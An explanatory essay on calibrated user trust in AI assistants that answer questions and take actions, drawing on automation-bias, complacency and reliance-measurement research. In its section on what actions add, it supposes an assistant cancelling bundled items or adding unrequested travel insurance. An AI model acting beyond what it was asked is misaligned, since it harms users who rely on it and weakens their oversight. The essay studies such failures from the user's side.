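# Calibrated user trust in AI systems that both answer questions and take actions

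## What is calibrated trust, and what changes when a system acts as well as answers?

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable a system is at the task at hand. The idea comes from research on pilots, ships' crews and factory operators, who must judge when to rely on an automatic system and when to step in. It now applies to AI assistants, many of which answer questions with links to sources and also make bookings and purchases, send messages, delete files and run code for the user. Engineers call a system an agent when it carries out a series of actions with tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line, and an assistant may contain one. Users who trust an assistant too much can lose money or files to its mistakes, while those who trust it too little do tasks by hand that it would have done well, or never ask it questions it could have answered. Few experiments have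 given the same people one system for both functions, so most of the evidence comes from studies of answering alone or acting alone.

### One errand, four decisions

Suppose a traveller with a return ticket wants to fly out on Sunday instead of Friday. The traveller asks an assistant what the airline refunds. The assistant replies that passengers who cancel more than 24 hours before departure get their money back, and links to the airline's refund page. The traveller then tells it to cancel the flight and rebook for Sunday. The assistant signs in to the airline's site, cancels the old booking, buys a new ticket with a stored card and reports that it has finished.

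All this can happen inside one short conversation, but the traveller has four separate things to decide:

1. Whether to believe the answer. The link makes a check cheap. It might turn up a rule that exists but covers only flexible fares, while the traveller holds a saver fare.
2. Whether to delegate the task. The accuracy of the refund rule has little bearing on this. The traveller needs to know whether the assistant can work the airline's site and pick out the right booking.
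3. Whether to approve each action. Many assistants stop before a consequential step and show a permission prompt, a request that the user allow or refuse that one action. The prompt may ask about cancelling Friday's flight without mentioning that the assistant has not yet secured a seat on Sunday.
4. Whether to accept the report that the work is done. The airline may have issued a voucher instead of a refund, or the payment for the new ticket may have failed after the assistant moved on.

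People who are careful about letting a system act may still accept its answers without checking them. For example, someone who would never let software use their credit card may believe what it says about a refund rule without opening the link to the source.

The most widely used assistants now both answer questions and take actions. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI released ChatGPT Work, an agent inside ChatGPT. OpenAI describes it in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) as moving "beyond answering questions" to work across the user's apps and files, for hours if necessary. On 17 November Josh Woodward, the Google vice president responsible for the Gemini app, announced that its task mode was now free in six countries (Woodward (2026), in *Put Gemini to work for you*). The app already had more than a billion monthly users, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini's $19.99 task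 mode goes free in 6 countries*. Users switch from answers to actions with a Chat/Task toggle on the home screen, according to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026). Woodward conceded there that testing had not eliminated all mistakes, a general warning that does not help users tell a risky errand from a safe one.

Far more people have used AI systems for answers than for actions. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. The Chinese outlet 三易生活, in *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026), reported an official figure of more than 35 million users for ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, or about 3% of the total. When they first delegate a task, most of the other 97% will probably have little to go on besides how good or bad the system's past answers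 were.

### Where the terms come from

The standard vocabulary for these failures comes from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 classified the ways people deal with automation. They defined "use" as choosing to switch automation on or off, and "misuse" as relying on it too much, which leads operators to monitor it poorly or let it bias their decisions.

"Disuse" meant neglecting automation, and Parasuraman and Riley attributed much of it to false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. Suppose a detector catches nearly every fault and misfires on only one check in a hundred. If a real fault occurs once in 10,000 checks, operators will get roughly 100 false alarms for each true one, and they will probably start ignoring some of the alarms.

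They used their fourth term, "abuse", for cases where designers and managers are at fault because they automate functions without due regard for human performance and leave the operator with whatever role remains. A user whose only part in an errand is to press "allow" arguably has such a role.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, argued that trust does much to explain why people misuse and disuse automation. In one case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a case of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or a person, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty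 and vulnerability. Trust in this sense applies to the traveller, who has a ticket to lose, but hardly to someone who asks about refunds out of curiosity and has nothing at risk.

Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting an answer, delegating a task or approving an action. Lee and See took the distinction between trust and reliance from a model in social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances can make reliance differ from trust. A traveller who half distrusts the assistant may still let it rebook a trip because a meeting starts in two minutes. Another who trusts it completely may rebook by hand because explaining the trip would take longer.

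A rival definition, which Lee and See called the most widely used, treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. They objected that if trust is defined as an intention or a behaviour, researchers can't separate its effects from those of workload or self-confidence. The objection seems right for assistants, which people often use just to save time. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025), a paper on large language models (the kind of AI behind these assistants), describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable but distinguishes it from reliance, and adds that the relationship between the two is not linear.

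Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches the system's capabilities. Lee and See drew it as a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. Trust matches capability on the diagonal, and the areas above and below it represent overtrust and distrust. Low trust in a bad system therefore counts as well calibrated. Lee and See also described resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A user with poor resolution trusts an excellent system and a mediocre one about equally. Specificity is whether a person trusts a particular function at a particular time or the system as a whole over the long run.

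Functional specificity is the property that matters most for a system with two jobs. A hypothetical assistant might answer 95% of refund questions correctly but complete only 75% of rebookings correctly. A user who has only asked questions, and who extends the same 95% trust to rebookings, will overtrust them by 20 points. A user who has tried both and settled on an overall trust level of 85% is exactly right on average, but undertrusts the answers by 10 points and overtrusts the rebookings by 10.

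Lee and See also sorted the evidence on which people base their trust into three kinds: performance (what the system does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). The good answers the traveller has received are evidence of the assistant's performance, but only at answering questions. To trust it with rebooking as well, the traveller has to infer from them that whatever process makes the assistant good at reading refund rules also makes it good at filling in booking forms. That might be true, but the traveller has no direct evidence for it, and Lee and See warned that trust with a single basis can be volatile.

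A user whose trust is perfectly calibrated can still accept wrong answers. If the user knows that 95 answers in 100 are right and accepts all 100, five of the accepted answers will be wrong. Appropriate reliance is a stricter standard, which requires the user to accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones.

People can miss that standard in either direction. Ibrahim and colleagues give the common definition of overreliance as adopting an output that is wrong or delegating when delegation is undesirable. For a system that acts, it also has to cover allowing an action that is harmful or that nobody requested. Underreliance is rejecting, redoing or never requesting work that the system would have done well. Both can occur at each of the traveller's decisions:

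| Decision | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Believe the answer | Accepting the 24-hour rule when it does not cover a saver fare | Dismissing a correct rule and giving up on the Sunday flight |
| Delegate the task | Handing over a complicated group booking that the assistant cannot manage | Spending half an hour on a change it would have made correctly |
| Approve each action | Allowing the cancellation before a Sunday seat is secure | Refusing a correct purchase and starting again by hand |
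| Accept the report | Leaving for the airport when payment for the new ticket failed | Booking a second ticket although the first purchase went through |

Automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid's output replace one's own checking, is one cause of overreliance. Experimenters who study it count two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong advice despite available evidence against it. For example, the traveller relies on the assistant's answer and cancels, although the booking confirmation in their inbox is marked non-refundable. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. If the Sunday flight lands after the last train and the assistant doesn't mention trains, the traveller may not think to check the timetable, even if they would have done so when booking alone. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that researchers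 often describe overreliance as errors of commission. With an agent, omissions probably deserve at least equal weight, because the user sees little of the work beyond what the agent displays.

### What actions add

Actions have side effects, whereas an answer changes nothing outside the conversation until somebody acts on it. The traveller asked to move one flight, but the same booking may also hold the return leg, a seat choice and a prepaid suitcase, and cancelling the booking may cancel all of them. The assistant may also add something the traveller didn't request, such as travel insurance that it left ticked on the payment page. An action that goes beyond what the user asked for or authorised is overreach, and a user who checks only whether the Sunday ticket exists will not notice it.

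Some steps also cannot be undone, and this changes how much reliability is enough. Ibrahim and colleagues cite models in which reliance depends on how likely people think the system is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. A simplified version shows the effect. Let *p* be the probability that the assistant gets a job right, *B* the benefit to the user if it does, and *L* the loss if it does not, compared with a user who does the job alone without error. Relying on the assistant unchecked pays when

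*pB* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently *p* > *L* / (*B* + *L*).

Calibrated trust alone doesn't determine whether to rely on an assistant. The decision also depends on how much a mistake would lose compared with what a success would gain. Suppose a right answer saves ten minutes and a wrong one, discovered before any harm, wastes ten. The assistant then needs to be right more than half the time. Now suppose a correct rebooking saves the traveller effort worth $10, while a mistaken cancellation forfeits a $400 ticket. The required accuracy rises to 400/410, or about 98%. If the traveller correctly trusts the assistant to be right 90% of the time at both tasks, it is sensible to rely on it for the answer but not to let it cancel the ticket unsupervised.

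A check placed just before the irreversible step lowers that threshold if the user catches the error. Permission prompts are based on this reasoning, though users may not read them. Newsroom America reported that Google designed Gemini to pause for confirmation before critical steps such as clicking "Buy". Users can also set a spending cap in advance, which limits *L* directly.

The user may also be away while the system acts. A person who asks a question is normally there to read the reply, but according to OpenAI, ChatGPT Work can run scheduled tasks while the user is away from both computer and phone, and the user decides beforehand when it must ask for approval. Lee and See wrote that trust takes the place of supervision when direct observation becomes impractical, so an absent user relies on trust more than one who is watching. Absence also makes that trust harder to adjust. A traveller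 watching the screen can see the assistant struggle with the airline's calendar and take over, but one who comes back an hour later sees only what looks like a finished booking.

The refund answer came with a link to the airline's own page, but a report of finished work often has no equivalent source to check it against. Many agents show a trace, a record of their plan, steps, screenshots and reasons, but the agent produces that record itself. In one of Woodward's examples, Gemini telephoned two car dealerships, waited on hold, booked a service appointment and put it in his calendar. Because Gemini wrote the calendar entry, the entry would repeat the mistake if Gemini had misheard the time. Purchases are easier to check because Google supplies receipts and tracking information in its Wallet app. The traveller's booking is also fairly easy to check, since the airline keeps its own record and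 will usually email a confirmation, though someone still has to open it and read the date.

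## How can we tell whether a user trusts a system the right amount?

Before calling a user too trusting, we need some idea of how much checking would have been sensible. Checks take time, and most find nothing wrong. Reading the date in the airline's confirmation email takes a traveller perhaps half a minute, but skipping it isn't necessarily a sign of too much trust.

### When a check is worth its cost

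Let *p* now stand for the chance that the assistant's output is wrong, *d* for the chance that a check would find the error, *L* for the loss the user avoids by finding it, and *c* for the cost of the check. A user who never checks loses *pL* on average. A user who always checks pays *c* each time and still loses *L* when the check misses an error, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *d*). Checking is the cheaper policy when

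*p*(1 − *d*)*L* + *c* < *pL*, which simplifies to *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose an assistant gets 3% of answers and 3% of bookings wrong, and a check catches 80% of the errors and costs €0.50 of the user's time. If a wrong answer costs €20, checking an answer saves 0.03 × 0.8 × €20 = €0.48 on average. That is less than the check costs, so the user should accept the answer without checking. If a wrong booking costs €400, a check saves €9.60 on average, so the user should check the booking. A user who checks every booking but no answers may therefore trust the assistant equally at both tasks.

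With the other numbers fixed, checking starts to pay once the loss exceeds about €21. For the €400 booking, the assistant would have to make fewer than one error in 640 before the user could sensibly skip the check. (A check can also raise a false alarm and make the user redo good work. That cost belongs in *c*.)

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, cites evidence that people over-rely on AI less when a right answer is worth more to them. They scrutinize an unprofessional email to their boss more closely than a label for the mood of a tweet.

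Design affects *d* and *c*. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI's explanation helps a decision-maker only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. In the paper's example, if the AI says only that a maze has a way out, the user must solve the maze or trust the answer, but if the AI also highlights a path, the user can trace it in seconds. Many explanations instead list the features that most influenced the AI, which rarely shows whether the answer is right. When it doesn't, *d* is close to zero and checking is a waste of time, however high the stakes. The user can then only decide whether to rely on the system at all.

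Fok and Weld also distinguish outcome-graded reliance, which is judged by whether the accepted output was right, from strategy-graded reliance, which is judged by whether accepting it was the better bet beforehand. If a user leaves 100 of the €20 answers unchecked and three are wrong, the user over-relied three times when graded by outcome, but did nothing wrong when graded by strategy, because checking all 100 would have cost €50 to avoid an expected €48 of losses.

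### What an approval rate hides

For a company that runs an agent, the easiest thing to count is how often users approve its actions. Suppose two users each see 100 permission prompts and refuse three:

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions among the 100 | 10 | 3 |
| Refusals | 2 harmful actions, 1 harmless | 3 harmful actions |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Overreliance: harmful actions allowed | 8 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
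| Underreliance: harmless actions refused | 1 of 90 | 0 of 97 |

A user with a 97% approval rate could be like user A, who let through most of the harm, or like user B, who made no mistakes.

To tell them apart, somebody has to establish which actions were harmful, and even then a short record is weak evidence. User B's perfect score is based on three cases, and someone who misses 30% of harmful actions would still catch three in a row about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). When errors are rare, researchers must either collect very long records or plant errors themselves.

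Academic measures can have the same flaw. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched to its answer. Raees and Papangelis point out that neither measure shows whether people were right to agree or switch.

Even a score that takes correctness into account can mislead if it combines two kinds of error, following wrong advice and rejecting correct advice. In an experiment from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised participants' overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But participants who received wrong advice overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations made participants more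 willing to follow advice, with no sign that they became better at spotting bad advice.

### Measures that need the user's first answer

If the traveller already believed that the fare was refundable and the assistant agrees, accepting its answer doesn't show reliance, since the traveller would have said the same without it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by making people answer twice, once alone and once after they have seen the AI's advice. They then discard every case in which the person's first answer matched the advice. The remaining cases give two measures:

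- Relative AI reliance covers cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept their own answer.

AI reliance and self-reliance scores need to be read together, because someone who always switches to the AI's answer scores 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and someone who never switches scores the reverse.

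Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's answer, and the other half also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. Relative AI reliance was 30% without highlights and 39% with them, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 72% without highlights and 69% with them, which is not a reliable difference.

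Schemmer and colleagues took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but it looks less impressive beside the switching rates. People without highlights switched to the AI's answer in 30% of the cases where it would have corrected them and in 28% of the cases where it would have misled them. They hardly distinguished good advice from bad and mostly kept their own answers. With highlights, the figures were 39% and 31%, so people may have been slightly better at telling good advice from bad.

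The two measures can also move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations containing examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance. An average of the two might have shown no effect.

Both measures suit answers much better than actions. A traveller can usually guess a refund rule before asking about it. Before delegating a rebooking, though, they have no sequence of clicks to compare with the assistant's, and producing one would mean doing the job themselves. If they refuse a permission prompt, the task is left unfinished and they have no first answer to fall back on. A researcher could ask travellers to write down the date and fare they expect, but that would miss unexpected side effects, such as a cancelled return leg. For actions, it is more practical to measure the shares of harmful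 actions that users allow and harmless ones they refuse, because this only requires judging whether each action was harmful.

Trust is hard to measure in long conversations, even when the system only answers questions. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a chat has no clear point at which advice arrives, and that earlier replies may already have shaped what the user calls their own view. A user may also accept part of a reply and reject the rest.

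### Trusting too often, or trusting the wrong cases

Counting errors by type can point to the wrong remedy. Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100. A user accepts nine of the ten wrong outputs, corrects the tenth, and replaces five of the right ones with mistaken answers. Most of the user's errors come from accepting bad advice, which looks like overreliance. Yet the user gets 86 answers right and would have got 90 right by accepting everything. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) identified this contradiction in published studies and proposed a measure that avoids it.

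One framework defines a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. It then compares what the person earned with what an ideal decision-maker could have earned from the same information. Suppose a user and an AI disagree on 100 questions, and each correct final answer earns €1. The AI is right on 60 and the user on 40. If a perfectly attentive user could tell from the screen who is right on each question, an ideal decision-maker would earn €100.

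1. Always following the AI earns €60, and always following oneself earns €40. The better of these, €60, is the baseline.
2. The ideal decision-maker picks the right side every time and earns €100. Combining the two sources is therefore worth up to €40 more than the baseline.
3. The real user follows the AI 70 times, on 50 of the questions where it is right and 20 where it is wrong, and earns €70.
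4. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the AI exactly 70 times would pick all 60 questions where it is right and only 10 where it is wrong, and would earn €90.

The gap between €100 and €90 is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often. The gap between €90 and €70 is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues divide both by the €40 at stake, giving 25% and 50%. This user would gain more from help in judging when to follow the AI than from a general warning to trust it less.

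Real data can show a similar pattern. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law school admission test questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to improve performance because people over-relied on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

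The method was built for advice, and it too assumes that users have an answer of their own. But its arithmetic also works for approvals if the user can only allow or refuse an action. Suppose that, for user A in the table above, allowing a harmless action gains €1, allowing a harmful one costs €40, and refusing costs nothing. A perfect user would refuse all ten harmful actions and gain €90. A user who refused only three actions, as user A did, would lose at least €190, and user A loses €231. Of the €321 difference between user A and the perfect user, €280 comes from refusing too rarely and €41 from using one refusal on a harmless action. User A's main problem is the approval rate, the opposite of what the reanalysis found for the test-takers.

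The ideal user in these calculations knows only what is on the screen. If nothing in a prompt suggests that an action is harmful, even the ideal user might allow it, so the resulting loss doesn't count against a real user who allows it.

### Why questionnaires and behaviour come apart

In many studies, researchers ask people how much they trust a system. Schemmer and colleagues asked for agreement with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale, and the two groups averaged 4.45 and 4.40. The highlights changed how often people accepted correct advice but not how much they said they trusted the AI. Researchers also can't tell from a score of 4.45 whether people trusted the AI too much, because no level of accuracy corresponds to 4.45 out of 7. Asking "How many of 100 rebookings would it get right?" would at least produce a number that researchers could compare with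 the actual number.

Stated trust is also a poor guide to what people do. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and use of it, and found the average correlation was "quite low". When experimenters made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as use.

The same gap between reported trust and use appears with systems that carry out tasks. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports on 17 military aviators in a simulator where automation could take over any of four jobs. Neither a questionnaire on general trust in technology nor one on trust in this system predicted how much the aviators used it. They handed over some jobs, such as tracking, more readily than others, and they accepted the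 system's prompts more often when their workload was high. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate link between trust and use, but the result fits the larger review.

Some studies find a clearer connection between what people report and what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's advice, and accounted for about 18% of the variation. This may be partly because people were asked about their intentions to rely on the AI, which are closer to behaviour than a general feeling of trust. Schemmer and colleagues also found that people with more trust accepted more correct advice but resisted less of the wrong advice. Trust made them more compliant in general, so a higher trust score was not always a good sign.

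Time pressure, self-confidence and social comfort all contribute to the gap between trust and reliance. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, found that people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because social barriers kept them from approaching the experts.

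Questionnaires are still useful for studying trust as an attitude. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) relies on surveys and written answers and leaves out the rate at which programmers accept generated code, because acceptance is a behaviour. But *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of AI, concludes that a high or low trust score cannot establish good judgement. That requires knowing whether the user's trust changes with evidence about the system and whether their actions fit the risk of the task.

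### What the laboratory changes

Experimenters can measure overreliance precisely because they know which outputs are wrong, but they know this by arranging the errors themselves. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that judged hotel reviews with 86% accuracy, but to get enough errors to study, they selected reviews so that it was right on exactly half of the ones participants saw. A higher error rate makes checking sensible even when less is at stake. With the same *d* and *c* as before, a check is worthwhile when the loss exceeds about €21 at a 3% error rate, but from €1.25 at a 50% error rate. Participants who learn during the session how often the AI fails may become far more suspicious than they would be at home, while those who expect the accuracy of a normal product will look gullible.

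The stakes are also tiny. Participants in the hotel study earned 12 cents for each correct answer on top of a fixed payment. Even if the AI were wrong half the time and a check caught 80% of its errors, checking an answer would have been worth less than five cents, or about 14 seconds of work at €12 an hour. A participant who skipped a longer check may have made a sensible choice, and might still read every line before a €400 purchase.

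Participants also know they are being tested, and their only job is to judge the AI's output, whereas the traveller is packing and answering messages while the assistant works. This probably makes people in experiments more watchful, while low pay makes them less so, and nobody can say in general which effect is larger.

The two-step procedure can also distort the results, because people who have already committed to an answer may cling to it. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which could explain why their participants accepted so little correct advice. The people and systems studied also do not always resemble those of interest. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices and seven used a simulated AI.

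Outside the laboratory, the stakes are real, but usually no one has labelled the errors, and it would be unacceptable to plant a harmful action in someone's own bank account. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest recording whether people check, for example by counting clicks on sources, and following up to see whether they achieved what they wanted. For a flight booking, researchers could record whether the user opened the airline's confirmation email. If the booking was worth €400 and checking would have cost €0.50, a user who left the email unopened relied too much on the assistant, even if the date turned out to be right.

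## Why do people come to over-trust automated aids?

A traveller might leave the confirmation email for a €400 booking unopened because every earlier booking went through without trouble, or because they judged, perhaps quickly, that checking wasn't worth the effort. Researchers have developed each possibility into an explanation of overreliance. Nearly all the evidence below comes from people who received advice and then acted on it themselves, so it applies more directly to believing an assistant's answers than to supervising its actions.

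### Students and pilots with a fallible aid

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) called the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks done with and without a computer's help. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka writes that eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red zone. For half the students, an automated aid announced these events and told them how to respond.

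Each student faced 100 events over eight trials. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers told the students beforehand that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and the map were always right. A student who doubted the aid only had to look at another part of the screen to check it.

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
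|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid made omission errors, missing 41% of the events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The aided students also made commission errors, following 65% of the wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

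Even so, the aid helped the students overall. They gained about 11 correct responses from it and lost about six. If they had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would have stopped helping once it failed on roughly one event in five.

The students trusted the aid too little, judging by their estimates of its accuracy. It announced 94% of events, but on average they thought it announced 81%, and they were equally pessimistic about its instructions. They still let its mistakes through, so correcting those estimates would not have fixed the problem.

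Professional pilots make similar errors. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a cockpit display falsely announced an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, although they had been told during preparation that five other indicators of a fire were available. On a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running.

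Pilots who skip a check may not realise that they skipped it. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who described their decisions after a simulated flight were likely to remember confirming cues that had never appeared. A user's sincere report of having checked something is therefore weak evidence that they did.

### How uneventful use wears down checking

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey offered an influential explanation in a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They put attention at its centre and described a loop:

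1. A person has several things to do at once. Watching an aid that is usually right competes with tasks that plainly need attention, and the person gives those tasks more of it.
2. Nothing bad happens. The aid is right most of the time, and some of its mistakes do no visible harm.
3. The person learns that checking is unnecessary and does less of it. Parasuraman and Manzey use the term "learned carelessness" for this.
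4. When a serious error finally comes, the person knows little about what the system has been doing and is badly placed to catch it. If they do notice the failure, their trust falls and they start checking again.

Trust can grow too high because successes are much more common than failures. If an assistant gets 3% of bookings wrong, about 54% of its users (0.97²⁰) will have no errors in their first 20 bookings. If users have stopped checking and only half of the errors ever come to light, about 74% will see none. Checking would have revealed some of the small errors that keep people alert, so users who stop also lose the evidence that they need to check. Users probably also learn that checking is unnecessary when they are repeatedly asked to approve harmless actions.

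In Parasuraman and Manzey's account, a person can look at the right instrument without taking in what it shows, because they already expect it to agree with the aid. That would fit the pilots' false memories.

The student experiment supports part of this account. When a student ignored a gauge in the red zone, the gauge returned to a safe reading after ten seconds, so missing an event had no consequence in the simulation. But if the aid had freed the students' attention for the joystick, they should have steered better than the unaided group, and they did not do significantly better. They also reported putting in as much effort as that group. Perhaps they gave the attention to the aid's messages instead. Skitka's totals combine all eight trials, so they don't show whether the students checked less as the session went on, which is the central claim about learning.

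### When skipping a check is a reasonable choice

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) offer a rival account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they stand to gain from getting it right, and rely on the AI when engaging isn't worth it. On this view, overreliance is not an unavoidable flaw in human thinking.

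They tested this in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In some conditions the AI only named an exit. In others it also showed its path, and when its answer was wrong, the path went through a wall. This let the researchers change the cost of a check while they kept the AI's accuracy the same:

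- **Harder mazes.** When the AI only named an exit, people accepted more of its wrong answers in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the path made no reliable difference in either. In the largest mazes, which took the most work to solve alone, it reduced overreliance.
- **Harder explanations.** People accepted more wrong answers when the AI described its path in words ("left, up, right") than when it drew the same path on the maze. The written version was no better than having no explanation.
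- **Obvious errors.** When a change of colour marked the point where the path crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version.
- **Higher pay.** In an experiment with 114 people, participants accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

In the last experiment, people also placed a higher monetary value on explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to follow.

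Vasconcelos and colleagues varied three parts of the earlier rule for when to check (*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*): the effort a check took, the chance that it would reveal an error, and the value of a right answer. People responded in the direction the rule predicts. That does not mean they checked the right amount, because someone can check more when the stakes rise and still check far too little.

The experiments also do not test the learning account. To keep trust steady, the researchers stopped telling participants whether they were right after training ended, and never told them how accurate the AI was. In everyday use, people find out about some errors, and their expectations change.

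I think both accounts could be true of the same person. A run of good bookings lowers the user's estimate of *p*, and the user then makes a sensible decision based on that mistaken estimate. But the remedies differ. If the main problem is the time checking takes, designers should make checks quicker. If people have learned to be careless, they may need to see the system fail now and then.

Neither account explains the cockpit students' errors well. They overestimated the aid's failure rate, so a falsely low *p* can't be the cause, and looking at a gauge took very little effort. Those who attribute over-trust to the effort of checking could reply that the students were there for course credit and lost nothing by missing a gauge, and that if *L* is close to zero, even a glance isn't worth the effort.

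### Puzzles, diagnoses and language models

The students had a gauge they knew to be accurate, but someone who asks a language model a question often has nothing comparable on the screen. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that models can present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as facts, which removes a cue that people use with one another. They also suggest that people may accept a model's output by default when a task demands more thought than they can spare.

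Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the result "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition and reasoning. They contrast this with using a calculator or a satellite navigator, where a person hands over a limited task but keeps thinking about the larger one. Their three experiments gave 1,372 people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

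In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever they liked. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short rationale. People consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

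People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence. The wrong answers were ones that people tend to think of for themselves, and unaided participants got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so some of those who "followed" the chatbot would have made the same mistake without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm, but it includes puzzles on which people never opened the chat. If they did as well on those as unaided people, their accuracy on the puzzles where they used the chat fell by about 27 points. That is still a large effect, but it doesn't show whether people stopped thinking or thought about the answer and found it convincing.

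Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence by about 12 points, from 65% to 77%. Their accuracy rose by only five or six points, averaged over right and wrong advice.

Shaw and Nave's second experiment tests whether people accept bad advice because checking it takes time and effort. Some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle, which should have made checking harder and led them to accept more bad advice. But people followed 72.3% of wrong answers under time pressure and 74.6% without it. The test is imperfect because consulting the chatbot also takes time, and people under pressure used it slightly less.

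In the third experiment, participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. Shaw and Nave report that this may have weakened cognitive surrender but did not eliminate it. Wrong advice still lowered accuracy. Because the experiment combined pay with feedback, it can't separate the effect of higher stakes, which matter more in the cost account, from the effect of seeing the AI fail, which matters more in the learning account.

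In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the physicians were given error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

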